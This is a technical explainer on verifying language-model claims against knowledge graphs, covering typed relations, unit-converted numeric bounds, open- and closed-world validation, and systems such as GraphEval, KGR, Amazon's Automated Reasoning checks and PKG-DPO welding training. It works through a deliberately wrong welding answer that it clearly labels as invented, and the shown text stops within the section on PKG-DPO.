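# Checking language-model claims against knowledge graphs: typed relations, numeric bounds and their limits

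## How a knowledge graph can check a sentence

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between entities. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "aluminium welding" (subject) "requires" (relation) "alternating current" (object). Some graphs are enormous. *Is SHACL Suitable for Data Quality Assessment?* (2025) mentions those of Google and Amazon, as well as the open Wikidata, DBpedia and YAGO. Engineering graphs tend to be far smaller. *PKG-DPO* (Kulkarni, Sawa and colleagues, 2025), a method for training a language model on welding knowledge, used one with 156 entities and 423 relationships.

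Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write fluent text without consulting a knowledge graph, and some of what they write is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Researchers call this hallucination. A graph can help against it at three points. Before the model answers, software can find the relevant triples and place them in the prompt, which is called graph retrieval. After the model answers, software can compare the text with the graph and flag or correct any conflicts. During training, developers can use the graph to reward answers that respect its rules and penalise those that break them. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) divides the methods in much the same way, into training, inference and validation stages. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review article, divides the training stage further, into adding graph facts to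 the training text, changing the model's architecture or training objective, and adapting a finished model afterwards.

Checking an answer, or scoring it in training, means deciding whether a claim agrees with the triples in the graph. The meaning of the links determines how many of these cases software can decide.

### The test each relation permits

If a graph joins "aluminium" to "alternating current" with the label "related to", hardly any sentence about the two could conflict with it. A typed relation is a link whose label has a fixed meaning, which makes it possible to test a sentence against it. Kulkarni and colleagues use five types: CAUSES, PREVENTS, REQUIRES, INCOMPATIBLE_WITH and RANGES.

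The relation CAUSES has a direction. The welding graph holds the triple "high current CAUSES increased penetration", where penetration is the depth to which the weld melts into the metal. A sentence saying that more current deepens the weld matches the triple, while one saying that deep penetration increases the current reverses it. Software can count the reversal as an error only if it also has a rule that two things never cause each other, and that rule would be false for the many engineered systems that contain feedback. PREVENTS also has a direction, but it means that the first thing stops the second. The graph holds "proper cleaning PREVENTS porosity", so a sentence blaming porosity on proper cleaning conflicts with it.

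REQUIRES means that wherever the subject appears, the object must appear too. The object can appear without the subject, so recommending alternating current for some other metal does not violate the rule. INCOMPATIBLE_WITH means that two things must not appear together, in either order. The welding graph uses it to link high travel speed with thick sections. Software can apply that link only after somebody has decided how many millimetres per second count as high and how many millimetres count as thick.

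Numbers are checked against another kind of entry, the numeric bound, which is a lower or upper limit on a quantity, stored with its unit and the conditions under which it holds. For gas tungsten arc welding (GTAW, also called TIG), in which an arc burns between a tungsten electrode and the workpiece under an inert gas, the graph has bounds of 5 and 500 amperes on the current. Software converts the current in the answer to amperes and tests whether it is between 5 and 500, inclusive.

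The conversion is easy to get wrong. QUDT, a public ontology of quantities and units, gives every unit a multiplier that converts it to the corresponding international standard unit. If two units have multipliers N1 and N2, the factor for converting from the first to the second is N1/N2. For kiloamperes to amperes that is 1,000/1, so 0.6 kA becomes 600 A and exceeds the upper limit. A checker that compared bare numbers would also reject 0.6 kA, but because 0.6 is below the lower limit of 5, and it would reject an ordinary 0.2 kA for the same reason.

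A graph can also store an equation, which lets software recompute a quantity from others in the same answer. The one for welding is heat input, the energy that reaches the metal per unit length of weld:

heat input = (current × voltage × efficiency) ÷ travel speed

An ontology governs all these entries by formally describing which kinds of entity and relation a graph may contain and how they may combine. A domain axiom fixes what kind of thing may be the subject of a relation. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) give a simple example in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*: whatever has a birth date is a person. A range axiom fixes what kind of thing may be the object, so a birthplace, for instance, must be a place. This sense of "range" is unrelated to numeric bounds, which Kulkarni and colleagues confusingly label RANGES. In a welding ontology, a range axiom might state that the object of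 "has welding current" is an electric current. That axiom rules out 600 °C but allows 600 A, which only the numeric bound rules out.

### One wrong answer, claim by claim

Suppose somebody asks a model for settings to weld an aluminium plate. The model recommends GTAW with direct current, electrode negative, at 600 A and 12 V, with a travel speed of 3 mm/s and argon shielding gas at 9 litres a minute. It gives the efficiency as 0.6 and the heat input as 0.9 kJ/mm, and adds that the high current will produce deep penetration. The answer is invented, but nothing in its tone would make a beginner doubt it.

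Suppose also that software has already split the answer into claims, and that the graph holds two entries besides the links described above. The first is an efficiency factor of 0.6 for GTAW, taken from *What is the difference between heat input and arc energy?*, a page by the British welding research organisation TWI. The second is a ban on using direct current, electrode negative, together with argon on aluminium, based on advice from the welding engineer Armao in *Aluminum Workshop*. Each claim then gets a verdict of supported, contradicted or unknown.

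| Claim | Entry in the graph | Result of the test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High current gives deep penetration | High current CAUSES increased penetration | Same direction | Supported |
| Direct current | Aluminium welding REQUIRES alternating current | Condition not met | Contradicted |
| Direct current with argon | INCOMPATIBLE_WITH, for aluminium | Forbidden pair present | Contradicted |
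| 600 A | GTAW current from 5 to 500 A | 600 is above 500 | Contradicted |
| Efficiency 0.6 | GTAW efficiency factor 0.6 | Equal | Supported |
| Heat input 0.9 kJ/mm | Heat-input equation | Computed value is 1.44 kJ/mm | Contradicted |
| Argon at 9 litres a minute | Nothing about gas flow | No test possible | Unknown |

The heat input is 600 × 12 × 0.6 ÷ 3 = 1,440 joules per millimetre, or 1.44 kJ/mm. The test needs some tolerance, or it would reject a correct value rounded to 1.4. The result also depends on which convention the writer followed. TWI distinguishes heat input from arc energy, which leaves out the efficiency factor and would here be 2.4 kJ/mm, and notes that a number of American codes call arc energy "heat input". An engineer working to one of those codes could correctly write 2.4, and a check against the stored equation would wrongly flag it. Units can also cause errors, because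 TWI's page measures travel speed per minute. Our 3 mm/s is 180 mm per minute, and a program that put 180 into the equation without converting would get 0.024 kJ/mm, which is sixty times too small. The model's figure of 0.9 doesn't match any of these values.

The equation shows that the five figures cannot all be right, but not which one is wrong. A current of 375 A would give exactly 0.9 kJ/mm with everything else unchanged. Since 600 A independently violates the bound, the current is the natural figure to suspect, and a person correcting the answer would start there. A program that simply replaced 0.9 with 1.44 would make the answer consistent but leave the dangerous setting in place.

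Choosing direct current breaks both the REQUIRES link and the INCOMPATIBLE_WITH link, so two rows of the table describe the same mistake. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of the number of errors. The claim about penetration is true, but the advice around it is still wrong.

A system needs a rule for combining verdicts on individual claims into a verdict on the whole answer. Orzechowski and colleagues, who check database queries written by models, flag an answer if any check flags it. If no check flags it but at least one lacks the evidence to decide, the answer counts as unknown. Otherwise it passes. Under this rule, the welding answer is flagged. If everything except the gas flow were corrected, the answer would count as unknown.

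That last verdict means the graph lacks the information to decide the claim, which may still be true, so it is not a mild form of "contradicted". A flow of 9 litres a minute is about 19 cubic feet an hour, and Maxal's *Typical TIG Parameters For Fillet Welds In Aluminum* (2019), a table from a maker of aluminium welding wire, lists argon flows from 16 to 40 cubic feet an hour depending on thickness and position. If someone loaded that table into the graph, the checker could decide the claim once the answer also gave the thickness of the plate. A graph's coverage is the share of relevant claims that it has enough information to decide. A checker with low coverage can be very accurate on the claims it judges and still miss most errors.

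### Rules without their conditions

If the example instead gave 450 A for thin aluminium sheet, it would still pass the general bound of 5 to 500 A. Maxal's table gives typical currents of 70 to 100 A for sheet 1/16 inch (1.6 mm) thick in all but overhead welding, and 325 to 375 A for 3/8-inch (9.5 mm) plate welded flat. A current of 450 A is more than four times the highest typical value for the thin sheet and exceeds every figure in the table. It would very probably burn through the sheet. Passing the general bound shows only that GTAW equipment can plausibly run at that current, but a reader would take a green tick to mean much more.

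The remedy is to store the limit with its conditions, such as 70 to 100 A for GTAW of 1.6 mm aluminium in the flat position with alternating current. A single triple can't hold all of this, so the rule is usually made an entity of its own, with separate links to the process, the material, the thickness, the two limits and the unit. A conditional bound applies only when its conditions are known. If an answer leaves out the thickness, the checker falls back on the wide bound of 5 to 500 A or gives no verdict. Tighter rules therefore apply to fewer sentences, though they catch more of the errors in those sentences. Maxal's figures are typical values, so a current of 105 A on thin sheet deserves a query at most, whereas a negative efficiency is impossible under any conditions.

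The upper end of the general bound also depends on the type of TIG welding. Zmitrowicz, Kawiak and colleagues (2021), in *Microstructure and Mechanical Properties of Welded Joints of 1.4462 Duplex Steel*, tested keyhole TIG, a variant that drives the arc through the full thickness of a plate in one pass. Their power source could deliver 60 to 1,000 A. On steel 10 mm thick, 480 A did not penetrate fully, 490 A did, and at 533 to 583 A the pool of molten metal started to collapse. An upper limit of 500 A therefore falls in the middle of the range a researcher would want to try with this method. If the graph treats all TIG welding alike, it will flag sensible questions about keyhole TIG as errors.

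Links between words need conditions, just as numbers do. The rule that aluminium requires alternating current in TIG welding has a sound physical basis. Aluminium has a tough oxide film. TWI's *Job Knowledge 6* explains that the arc strips this film when the electrode is positive, but a positive electrode absorbs most of the heat and can melt. Alternating current switches between the two polarities, so it cleans the surface without destroying the electrode. TWI's *When do I use AC or DC for TIG welding?* states without qualification that alternating current "must be employed" for aluminium.

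Armao, however, says that direct current works well on aluminium if the electrode is negative and the shielding gas is pure helium. Welders used this method in the 1940s and 1950s. It gives deeper penetration than alternating current, but the arc no longer cleans the metal and the welder has to prepare the surface much more carefully. The unconditional REQUIRES link would therefore wrongly flag an answer that recommended this method. A better version applies the requirement only to aluminium welded under argon. The invented answer specified argon, so its verdict doesn't change. If it had named no gas, the verdict under the better rule would have been "unknown".

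The link that rules out direct current with argon also needs a condition specifying the metal. TWI lists argon as a suitable gas for steel and describes a negative electrode as the standard arrangement for direct current. Without "aluminium" attached to the link, a check would wrongly reject a routine steel weld.

Formal rigour does not protect against a premise that is too broad. *Structure Is Not Grounding*, an essay in the newsletter Semantically Speaking, makes this point about ontologies in general. Reasoning software works out what follows from the statements it has accepted, but this does not ensure that those statements are true. In the helium case, the software would reason correctly from the stored rule and reach a wrong verdict.

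### When a fact is missing

Often the graph has no entry that could decide a claim, and the verdict then depends on a convention. Under the open-world reading, a fact missing from the graph is unknown, while under the closed-world reading it counts as false or as a violation. Suppose an answer recommends 80 A for thin aluminium sheet and never mentions the type of current. Under the open-world reading, the answer does not contradict the REQUIRES link, because the writer may have had alternating current in mind. Under the closed-world reading, the answer fails because the required condition is absent.

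Two standards for graphs on the web treat missing facts differently. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), a language for writing ontologies from which software can draw inferences, takes the open-world reading. Semantically Speaking explains that under this reading, the absence of an assertion does not normally mean that the assertion is false. If an ontology contains an axiom that every weld has a current type, and nobody has recorded one for a particular weld, an OWL reasoner (the software that draws the inferences) concludes that the weld has some unnamed current type and reports no error.

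Under the open-world reading, wrong data can lead to odd inferences. If a model assigns a birth date to the city of Dublin, the axiom that whatever has a birth date is a person leads a reasoner to infer that Dublin is a person. The reasoner detects a contradiction only if the ontology also contains a disjointness axiom stating that no city is a person. Likewise, in the welding example, an answer that specifies direct current contradicts a requirement for alternating current only if the ontology states that a single weld cannot use both. Orzechowski and colleagues call a violation under both readings a contradiction and a violation under only the closed-world reading a mismatch.

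The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for validating graphs, with version 1.2 in draft (W3C, 2026). A user writes a "shape", a set of conditions that entities of some kind must meet, and a validator lists the entities that fail. A condition can set a minimum count, such as at least one name. If the graph records a given name for Bob but nothing under "name", the validator reports a violation, whereas an OWL reasoner would infer that Bob has a name the graph doesn't record.

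SHACL can also set minimum and maximum values for numbers. In the W3C example, the limits on age are 0 and 150. An age of 220 fails, and so does an age entered as the words "twenty one", because a validator must report a violation when it cannot make the comparison. A welding shape could set limits of 5 and 500 for current in the same way. These limits apply only to values that are present, so if an answer gives no current, no violation is reported unless the shape also requires a minimum count of one. A shape can also be "closed", which makes any property it does not list a violation. In the standard's example, a record fails because it includes a date of birth, which the shape does not list.

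A validation report shows whether the graph conforms, true or false, and identifies each failing entity, usually with the property and value responsible. It has no "unknown" result, so a checker that needs one has to determine it separately, for instance by first testing whether the graph holds anything relevant to the claim.

Many systems need both standards, inference to fill in what the ontology implies and validation afterwards, and errors can arise when the two are combined. In *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere*, Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt (2026) give the example of a shape that requires every person to have a name. In the ontology, every student is a person and a "student name" is one kind of name. SHACL validators must follow links between classes, so they will test students as persons, but they need not follow links between properties. A student with only a student name can therefore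 fail in one validator and pass in another that does more reasoning. Oudshoorn and colleagues wrote a tool that builds such ontology statements into the shape itself, which then requires a name or a student name. For a restricted part of OWL, they prove that the rewritten shapes give the same result on every graph as reasoning first and validating afterwards. A welding graph in which some triples use "amperage" and others "welding current" would have the same problem.

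When checking a model's answer, the better reading depends on whether a fact is missing from the answer or from the reference graph. If it is missing from the answer, the closed-world reading often makes sense, because a welder, for example, cannot use a procedure that omits the type of current. If it is missing from the reference graph, the open-world reading is usually safer, unless the graph contains a list known to be complete, such as the filler alloys approved for a particular job. Treating every gap in the reference graph as an error flags correct answers, and Orzechowski and colleagues traced a good part of the false alarms in their experiments to closed-world readings.

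## Breaking a written answer into claims: GraphEval and related systems

The welding example assumed that software had already split the answer into claims. That step can introduce errors before the graph is consulted, because it has to convert the model's sentences into the triples that a graph stores. Suppose a model gives this sound advice: "When welding aluminium under argon, do not use direct current, and set 0.09 kA for 1.6 mm sheet."

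### From a sentence to a verdict

The checker starts by extracting claims, usually by prompting a language model to list them as triples. For example, the sentence "Aluminium under argon must not have direct current, and 1.6 mm sheet takes 0.09 kA" contains two claims. The next step, entity linking, matches each name in a claim to an entity in the graph, so that "DC" and "direct current" lead to the same entity. *KEA Explain* (2025), a checker for general knowledge, uses an off-the-shelf linker to match names to Wikidata entities and then retrieves the triples that connect them. If the linker picks the wrong entity, the claim is checked against facts about something else.

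The software then converts 0.09 kA to 90 A and looks for entries that support or contradict each claim. The first claim follows from the requirement for alternating current, since one weld cannot use both alternating and direct current. The second is supported because 90 A is within the stored bounds of 70 to 100 A for 1.6 mm aluminium sheet. Both claims are supported, so the answer passes. If either had failed, the system could have corrected the answer or withheld it.

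Now suppose that the extraction drops a single detail from this correct sentence.

| Lost detail | Claim that reaches the graph | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | Aluminium under argon takes direct current | Contradicted: it requires alternating current |
| "for 1.6 mm sheet" | Aluminium takes 90 A | Contradicted: 9.5 mm plate takes 325 to 375 A |
| The "k" in "kA" | 1.6 mm sheet takes 0.09 A | Contradicted: the lower limit is 5 A |

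In every row the graph is right and the test works properly, but it checks a claim that nobody made. The same losses can also hide mistakes. If a model wrongly advised "do not use alternating current" and the extraction dropped the "not", the extracted claim would match the graph and pass.

Splitting text finely makes such losses more likely. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a conflict between isolating single facts and keeping the context that gives them their meaning. Splitting too little also causes errors. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found compound claims that the checker had treated as one unit and accepted on evidence for only a part. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. By that test, the thickness of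 the sheet has to stay in the claim. But applying the test requires already knowing a good deal about the right verdict, and there is no agreed formal standard to replace it. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form.

A system can withhold a verdict that its evidence doesn't support. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a language model judges a claim against retrieved passages, and a program then applies four rules to its reply. For example, a verdict of "supported" needs at least one passage that the model rated as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and the evidence must cover everything the claim asserts. If a verdict breaks a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information". These rules can catch a verdict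 that doesn't fit the model's own evidence, but they cannot restore a "not" that was dropped from the claim at an earlier step.

### GraphEval: testing triples against a supplied text

*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind from Amazon, tested whether a model's summary of an article was faithful to the article. It prompted a language model, Claude 2, to turn the summary into triples. An entailment model, a smaller model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then compared each triple with the article and estimated the probability that the triple was inconsistent with it. If the probability exceeded 0.5 for any triple, GraphEval flagged the whole summary and returned those triples.

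GraphEval's only graph is the one it builds from the summary. It has no typed relations or entity linking, and its relations are pieces of text. One example in the prompt turns a sentence about the pandemic into a triple whose relation is "had 3.6x times more cases of coronavirus than". An entailment model can compare that phrase with an article because it takes ordinary language as input. A lookup in a domain graph would fail because no graph has a relation with that name. The software would first need to store the number as a separate value, and it would need case counts for both countries.

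Checking a claim against a source text tests whether it is faithful to that text, so the result can differ from a check against a domain graph. Researchers call a statement that contradicts the source an intrinsic hallucination and one that cannot be confirmed from the source, but may still be true, an extrinsic hallucination. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which the reference text does not mention. GraphEval ought to flag the addition, whereas a graph of literary history might support it. The reverse happens when the source is wrong. If a welding manual contains a misprint of 900 A and a summary repeats it, GraphEval should pass the summary because it is faithful to the manual, but a graph with an upper limit of 500 A would contradict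 the figure.

Sansford and colleagues used three sets of news summaries that people had labelled for consistency: SummEval (1,600 summaries), QAGS-C (235) and QAGS-X (239). They ran three entailment models on each set, first on whole summaries and then on the triples. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of inconsistent summaries flagged (the catch rate) and the share of consistent summaries passed. Random guessing scores 50%.

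| Entailment model | SummEval, without → with triples | QAGS-C | QAGS-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0 → 71.5 | 63.5 → 72.2 | 75.5 → 75.2 |
| TRUE | 61.3 → 72.4 | 61.8 → 71.7 | 72.6 → 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9 → 79.2 | 75.6 → 78.1 | 79.0 → 79.6 |

The graph step raised balanced accuracy by an average of 6.2 percentage points, weighted by dataset size. It helped the weaker entailment models most and made almost no difference on QAGS-X, where the summaries average only 18 words. Sansford and colleagues suspect that such short texts rarely contain several facts to separate, and that extraction may lose some of their detail. Even the best score leaves many mistakes, and balanced accuracy does not separate missed hallucinations from false alarms. Flagging a summary whenever a single triple fails could produce many false alarms. If the entailment model wrongly rejected 5% of true triples,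 independently of one another, a correct summary with ten triples would have a 40% chance of being flagged.

The method's accuracy depends heavily on extraction. In *Graphing the Truth*, Agrawal (2025) later tried to improve the method by extracting triples from the article as well as the summary and comparing each summary triple only with its closest matches. On SummEval with HHEM, balanced accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than guessing. Agrawal suggests this was probably because the program counted every failed extraction as a hallucination. In the terms used here, it returned "contradicted" when it should have returned "unknown". A simpler method that skipped triples and checked each sentence together with its neighbours scored 70%, close to GraphEval's 71.5%. It took about half an hour, compared with eight hours for the version that matched triples.

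These figures all measure error detection. Sansford and colleagues also tested correction, by having a language model rewrite each flagged triple using the article and insert the new version into the summary. When rechecked with GraphEval, between 54% and 70% of the flagged summaries counted as fixed, depending on the data and the entailment model. A plain prompt to correct the summary fixed between 39% and 71% by the same measure, and did better in two of the nine comparisons. Because GraphEval was used both to find the errors and to check the corrections, Sansford and colleagues call the corrections only "believed" and recommend human assessment. The experiment therefore does not establish how far the hallucination rate fell.

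### KGR: revising a draft with facts from a graph

Guan, Liu and colleagues had already built a system, KGR, that does consult an existing graph, Wikidata (*Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, 2023). When asked for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, ChatGPT answered that Nicolas Chopin was born on 17 June 1771. KGR extracts that claim from the draft, identifies the entities in it, retrieves their triples and selects the relevant ones. Wikidata gives 15 April 1771, so KGR rewrites the draft. Retrieval based on the question alone might have missed this fact, because Nicolas Chopin's name isn't in the question.

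A repair can expose or create another error, so KGR can repeat the cycle. One question asked which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. The draft said that he died in Moscow, the capital of the Central Federal District. The first round corrected Moscow to Rome but left the rest of the sentence unchanged, so the draft now described Rome as the capital of a Russian district. The second round changed the district to Lazio, which is the right answer.

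Guan and colleagues tested KGR on 50 questions from each of three sets and counted answers that matched the reference exactly. With KGR, ChatGPT's score rose from 22% to 58% on Simple Question, from 42.9% to 53.1% on Mintaka and from 18.4% to 32.7% on HotpotQA. The gain over the unaided model is large, but the gain from checking the draft is much less certain. When ChatGPT was given facts related to the question before it answered, it scored 54% on Simple Question, two questions out of 50 behind KGR. With text-davinci-003, giving the facts first scored 56% and KGR scored 54%. On Mintaka, prompting ChatGPT to reason step by step matched KGR's 53.1%. Simple Question also favours any graph method, because its makers built the questions from a knowledge graph.

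These scores measure the accuracy of final answers after repair, so they come closer than GraphEval's scores to measuring a reduction in errors. They still don't measure the hallucination rate, because an answer can match the reference while the reasoning around it contains false statements, and a model can lose points for leaving a question unanswered, which is not a hallucination.

KGR's errors came mostly from selecting entities and facts, and less often from extracting claims or making the final comparison. In a test on Mintaka, the language model found 60% of the correct entities, and only 45% of the entities it picked were correct. It tended to pick common words such as "films" or "apple", which brought in many useless triples. Retrieving more triples made it more likely that the decisive one was included, but harder for the model to pick it out. A small engineering graph would return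 fewer useless triples, but it would also contain fewer of the facts needed.

KGR relies on the graph containing the fact it needs. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose object in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations* (2026) that chatbots often get questions that no single graph fully covers, and that long answers mix facts, errors and opinions. An answer about microwave ovens might correctly list their uses and then call them the best kitchen appliance. No triple can settle that last claim, so it would be a mistake to use the graph to "correct" it.

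Dolci and colleagues propose a framework that first decides whether an answer needs fact-checking, then compares each claim with several graphs and tells the user when it cannot verify something. Where a graph has a gap, a language model may predict the missing link. A checker would have to keep predicted links apart from the stored facts, because they are guesses by the same kind of system the checker is meant to test. Otherwise, an error in one model could confirm an error in another. Dolci and colleagues have yet to implement and test the framework's modules, so there are no results on whether it detects or reduces hallucinations.

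### MeasHalu: extracting measurements

To apply a numeric bound, a checker has to extract each number together with its unit, the thing it measures and its conditions. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *MeasHalu*, trained models to extract all of these from scientific papers. They first trained the models on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a score for each output steers the training. For quantities, the score is a weighted sum of four terms:

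R = w₁·r(format) + w₂·r(scope) + w₃·r(fabrication) + w₄·r(misclassification)

The format term rewards a fixed layout. The scope term penalises strings such as "Fig. 1", which contain a number but measure nothing, and any output that does not match the human annotation. The fabrication term penalises an output that a quantity parser cannot read as a number or physical quantity, and the misclassification term penalises one that includes neighbouring words. Despite its name, the fabrication term misses an invented "450 A", because the parser can read it. Only comparison with the annotation can expose the error, and a model reading a new paper has no annotation to compare with. The comparison still helps in training, since the largest model's score on quantities fell from 0.849 to 0.739 without the scope term.

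The scores here are F1 scores, which combine the share of extracted items that are right with the share of right items that the model finds. On the full task in MeasEval, a public benchmark, the largest MeasHalu model scored 0.512. Although it has only 7 billion parameters, it beat the best results that Huang and colleagues got from GPT-5 (0.406) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.440), both since superseded. It scored slightly below the winner of the original 2021 competition, a combination of six models that scored 0.519.

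The scores for each type matter more for a graph checker. The model scored 0.848 on quantities and 0.860 on units, but only 0.170 on qualifiers, the conditions that limit a measurement. In the welding sentence, it would be much more likely to recover "0.09 kA" than a condition that figure depends on. Storing conditional bounds in a graph, as the previous section recommended, helps little if the checker cannot extract the conditions from the answer.

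Huang and colleagues describe their result as a large reduction in hallucination, but F1 also rises when a model misses fewer real measurements. The scores measure how well the model extracts measurements, not whether it detects or reduces the number of false claims in a chatbot's answers.

### Automated Reasoning checks: from sentences to logic

Amazon Web Services sells a checker that translates text into formal logic instead of triples. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, first appeared in November 2025 and describes how the checker works. A language model reads a company's policy document and writes a list of typed variables and a list of rules that connect them. For a park's admission policy, "is low season" is a true-or-false variable, the fee is a number, and one rule sets the low-season fee at 75% of the regular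 one. This policy model takes the place of the knowledge graph, and experts can inspect and correct it before anyone uses it.

When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, three language models each translate the exchange into a premise P and a conclusion C. A solver, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, tests them against the policy model M:

- Valid: M and P together imply C.
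- Invalid: M and P together imply that C is false.
- Satisfiable: they imply neither.

These results correspond to supported, contradicted and unknown. Other results cover a premise that contradicts the policy, text that does not fit the policy's variables, and translations that disagree. By default, all three translations must agree.

In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can afford to visit the park in low season, and the chatbot says no. The visit costs $35.75 with the ordinary senior discount, but the park also sells credits below face value, and a visitor who uses 15 of them pays about $35.34 despite getting a smaller discount. The solver finds both cases and returns "satisfiable", so the service does not approve the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the same answer when asked to judge it.

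An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. The service approved 169 right answers and 10 wrong ones. They report this as 99.4% "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. The precision, or share of approved answers that were right, was 94.4%. The service also failed to approve 85% of the right answers (962 of 1,131).

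An and colleagues defend the choice of measure by arguing that a company running a chatbot cares how often a request ends in a wrong approval. A customer looking at an approved answer would care more about precision, and by that measure the logical checker's advantage over simpler methods is small. A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, reached 92.7% precision on the same answers, approving 622 right ones and 49 wrong ones. The logical checker is the better choice if a wrong approval is very harmful and staff can handle everything it declines. It would be hard to use for a business that needs most correct answers approved without staff review.

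Much of the caution comes from the translation step. With one translation instead of three, the service approved 317 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Requiring the translations to agree removed most of the wrong approvals and nearly half of the right ones. Agreement suggests that a translation is faithful but doesn't prove it, because three models can misread a sentence in the same way. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett instead translate the logic back into ordinary language, formalise it again and check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This can locate the step that changed the meaning, but it misses mistakes that survive the round trip.

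The rules also need checking. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated got no refund under the first policy model. The document lists exceptions elsewhere, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board, but the automatic translation had not connected them to the rule. After several hours of human correction, the number of wrong answers approved fell from two to none, and the share of right answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The test had only 62 cases, 18 of them wrong answers, and only about a third had been kept out of the correction process.

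Even a correct translation and proof can leave the reader with a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people regularly infer more from a statement than it logically implies. The 450 A setting for thin sheet, which passed the general bound, could mislead a reader in this way.

Beyond detection, An and colleagues fed the solver's findings back to a language model so that it could revise its answers. On real company policies, the share of answers that the service classed as valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. However, the service was again checking answers revised using its own findings, and a comparison in the same paper shows that this can be misleading. With another checker, which uses a language model to judge each passage, revision raised the share of approved answers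 from 38.7% to 100%. After revision, that checker approved answers to all 14 questions that people had marked as impossible to answer from the documents, while Amazon's service approved an answer to one of them.

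## Penalising rule violations in training: the PKG-DPO welding experiment

The checkers described so far examine an answer after a model has written it. Kulkarni and colleagues, engineers at the American toolmaker Milwaukee Tool, used their welding graph during training so that the model would break fewer rules in the first place. Their method, PKG-DPO, combines this "physics knowledge graph" with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They report 17% fewer rule violations than the nearest alternative. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison behind it is weak, and the method's published formula would not work as printed.

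### The graph and the training pairs

The graph's 156 entities are materials, welding processes, operating parameters, material properties and constraint definitions. Its 423 relationships draw on thermodynamics, heat transfer, the kinetics of phase changes and models of stress and strain. Kulkarni and colleagues also wrote 15 core constraints as formulas, which relate, for example, heat input to penetration depth and cooling rate to the metal's microstructure. Some limits in the graph apply to any process: temperatures stay above −273.15 °C, currents and voltages are positive, and no efficiency exceeds 100%. The invented welding answer from the first section, with its 600 A of direct current, satisfies all of these limits and breaks only the narrower rules about TIG welding, aluminium and heat input.

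The training data has 10,250 entries, including 2,010 on process principles, 1,650 on equipment set-up and 500 on procedures and codes. Each preference pair has a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Welding and metallurgy experts annotated the pairs for understanding of thermal physics, metallurgical accuracy, technical precision, physics-based reasoning and practical use. The experiment used Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft.

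### Direct preference optimisation

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then sample new answers from the language model and train it to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. DPO trains the language model directly on stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

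Let x be the question, y_w the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. Let π be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of it from before training. DPO gives each answer an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

r(y) = β × log[π(y given x) ÷ π_ref(y given x)]

The loss for one pair is then

L_DPO = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

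At the start the two models are identical, so both rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the chosen answer's reward to 0.5 and lowers the rejected answer's to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.31. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight of σ(r(y_l) − r(y_w)). That weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 after these changes, so a pair has less effect on training once the model orders it correctly. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point.

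A preference pair records which answer won but not why, so what DPO teaches depends on how the winning answers differ from the losing ones. It can teach accuracy if the winners contain fewer errors, but if they mostly contain more numbers, the model can learn to write more numbers.

### Searching the graph for reasoning paths

PKG-DPO also scores the reasoning in an answer by looking for paths through the graph. The search is breadth-first, which means that it examines everything one link away from the starting point before anything two links away. It takes a list of source entities, a list of target concepts and a maximum depth, and proceeds as follows:

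1. Put each source entity in a queue as a path of its own.
2. Take the next path from the queue, and discard it if it exceeds the maximum depth.
3. If the last entity on the path has a link to a target, save the path.
4. Extend the path to every neighbour of that entity and add the new paths to the queue.
5. Stop when the queue is empty or there are ten saved paths.

Suppose the graph held the triple "increased penetration CAUSES burn-through" as well as "high current CAUSES increased penetration". A search from "high current" to "burn-through" would find no direct link, so it would follow the links through "increased penetration" and save that path. The software then drops any path that violates a constraint and checks numerical predictions against the heat-input equation.

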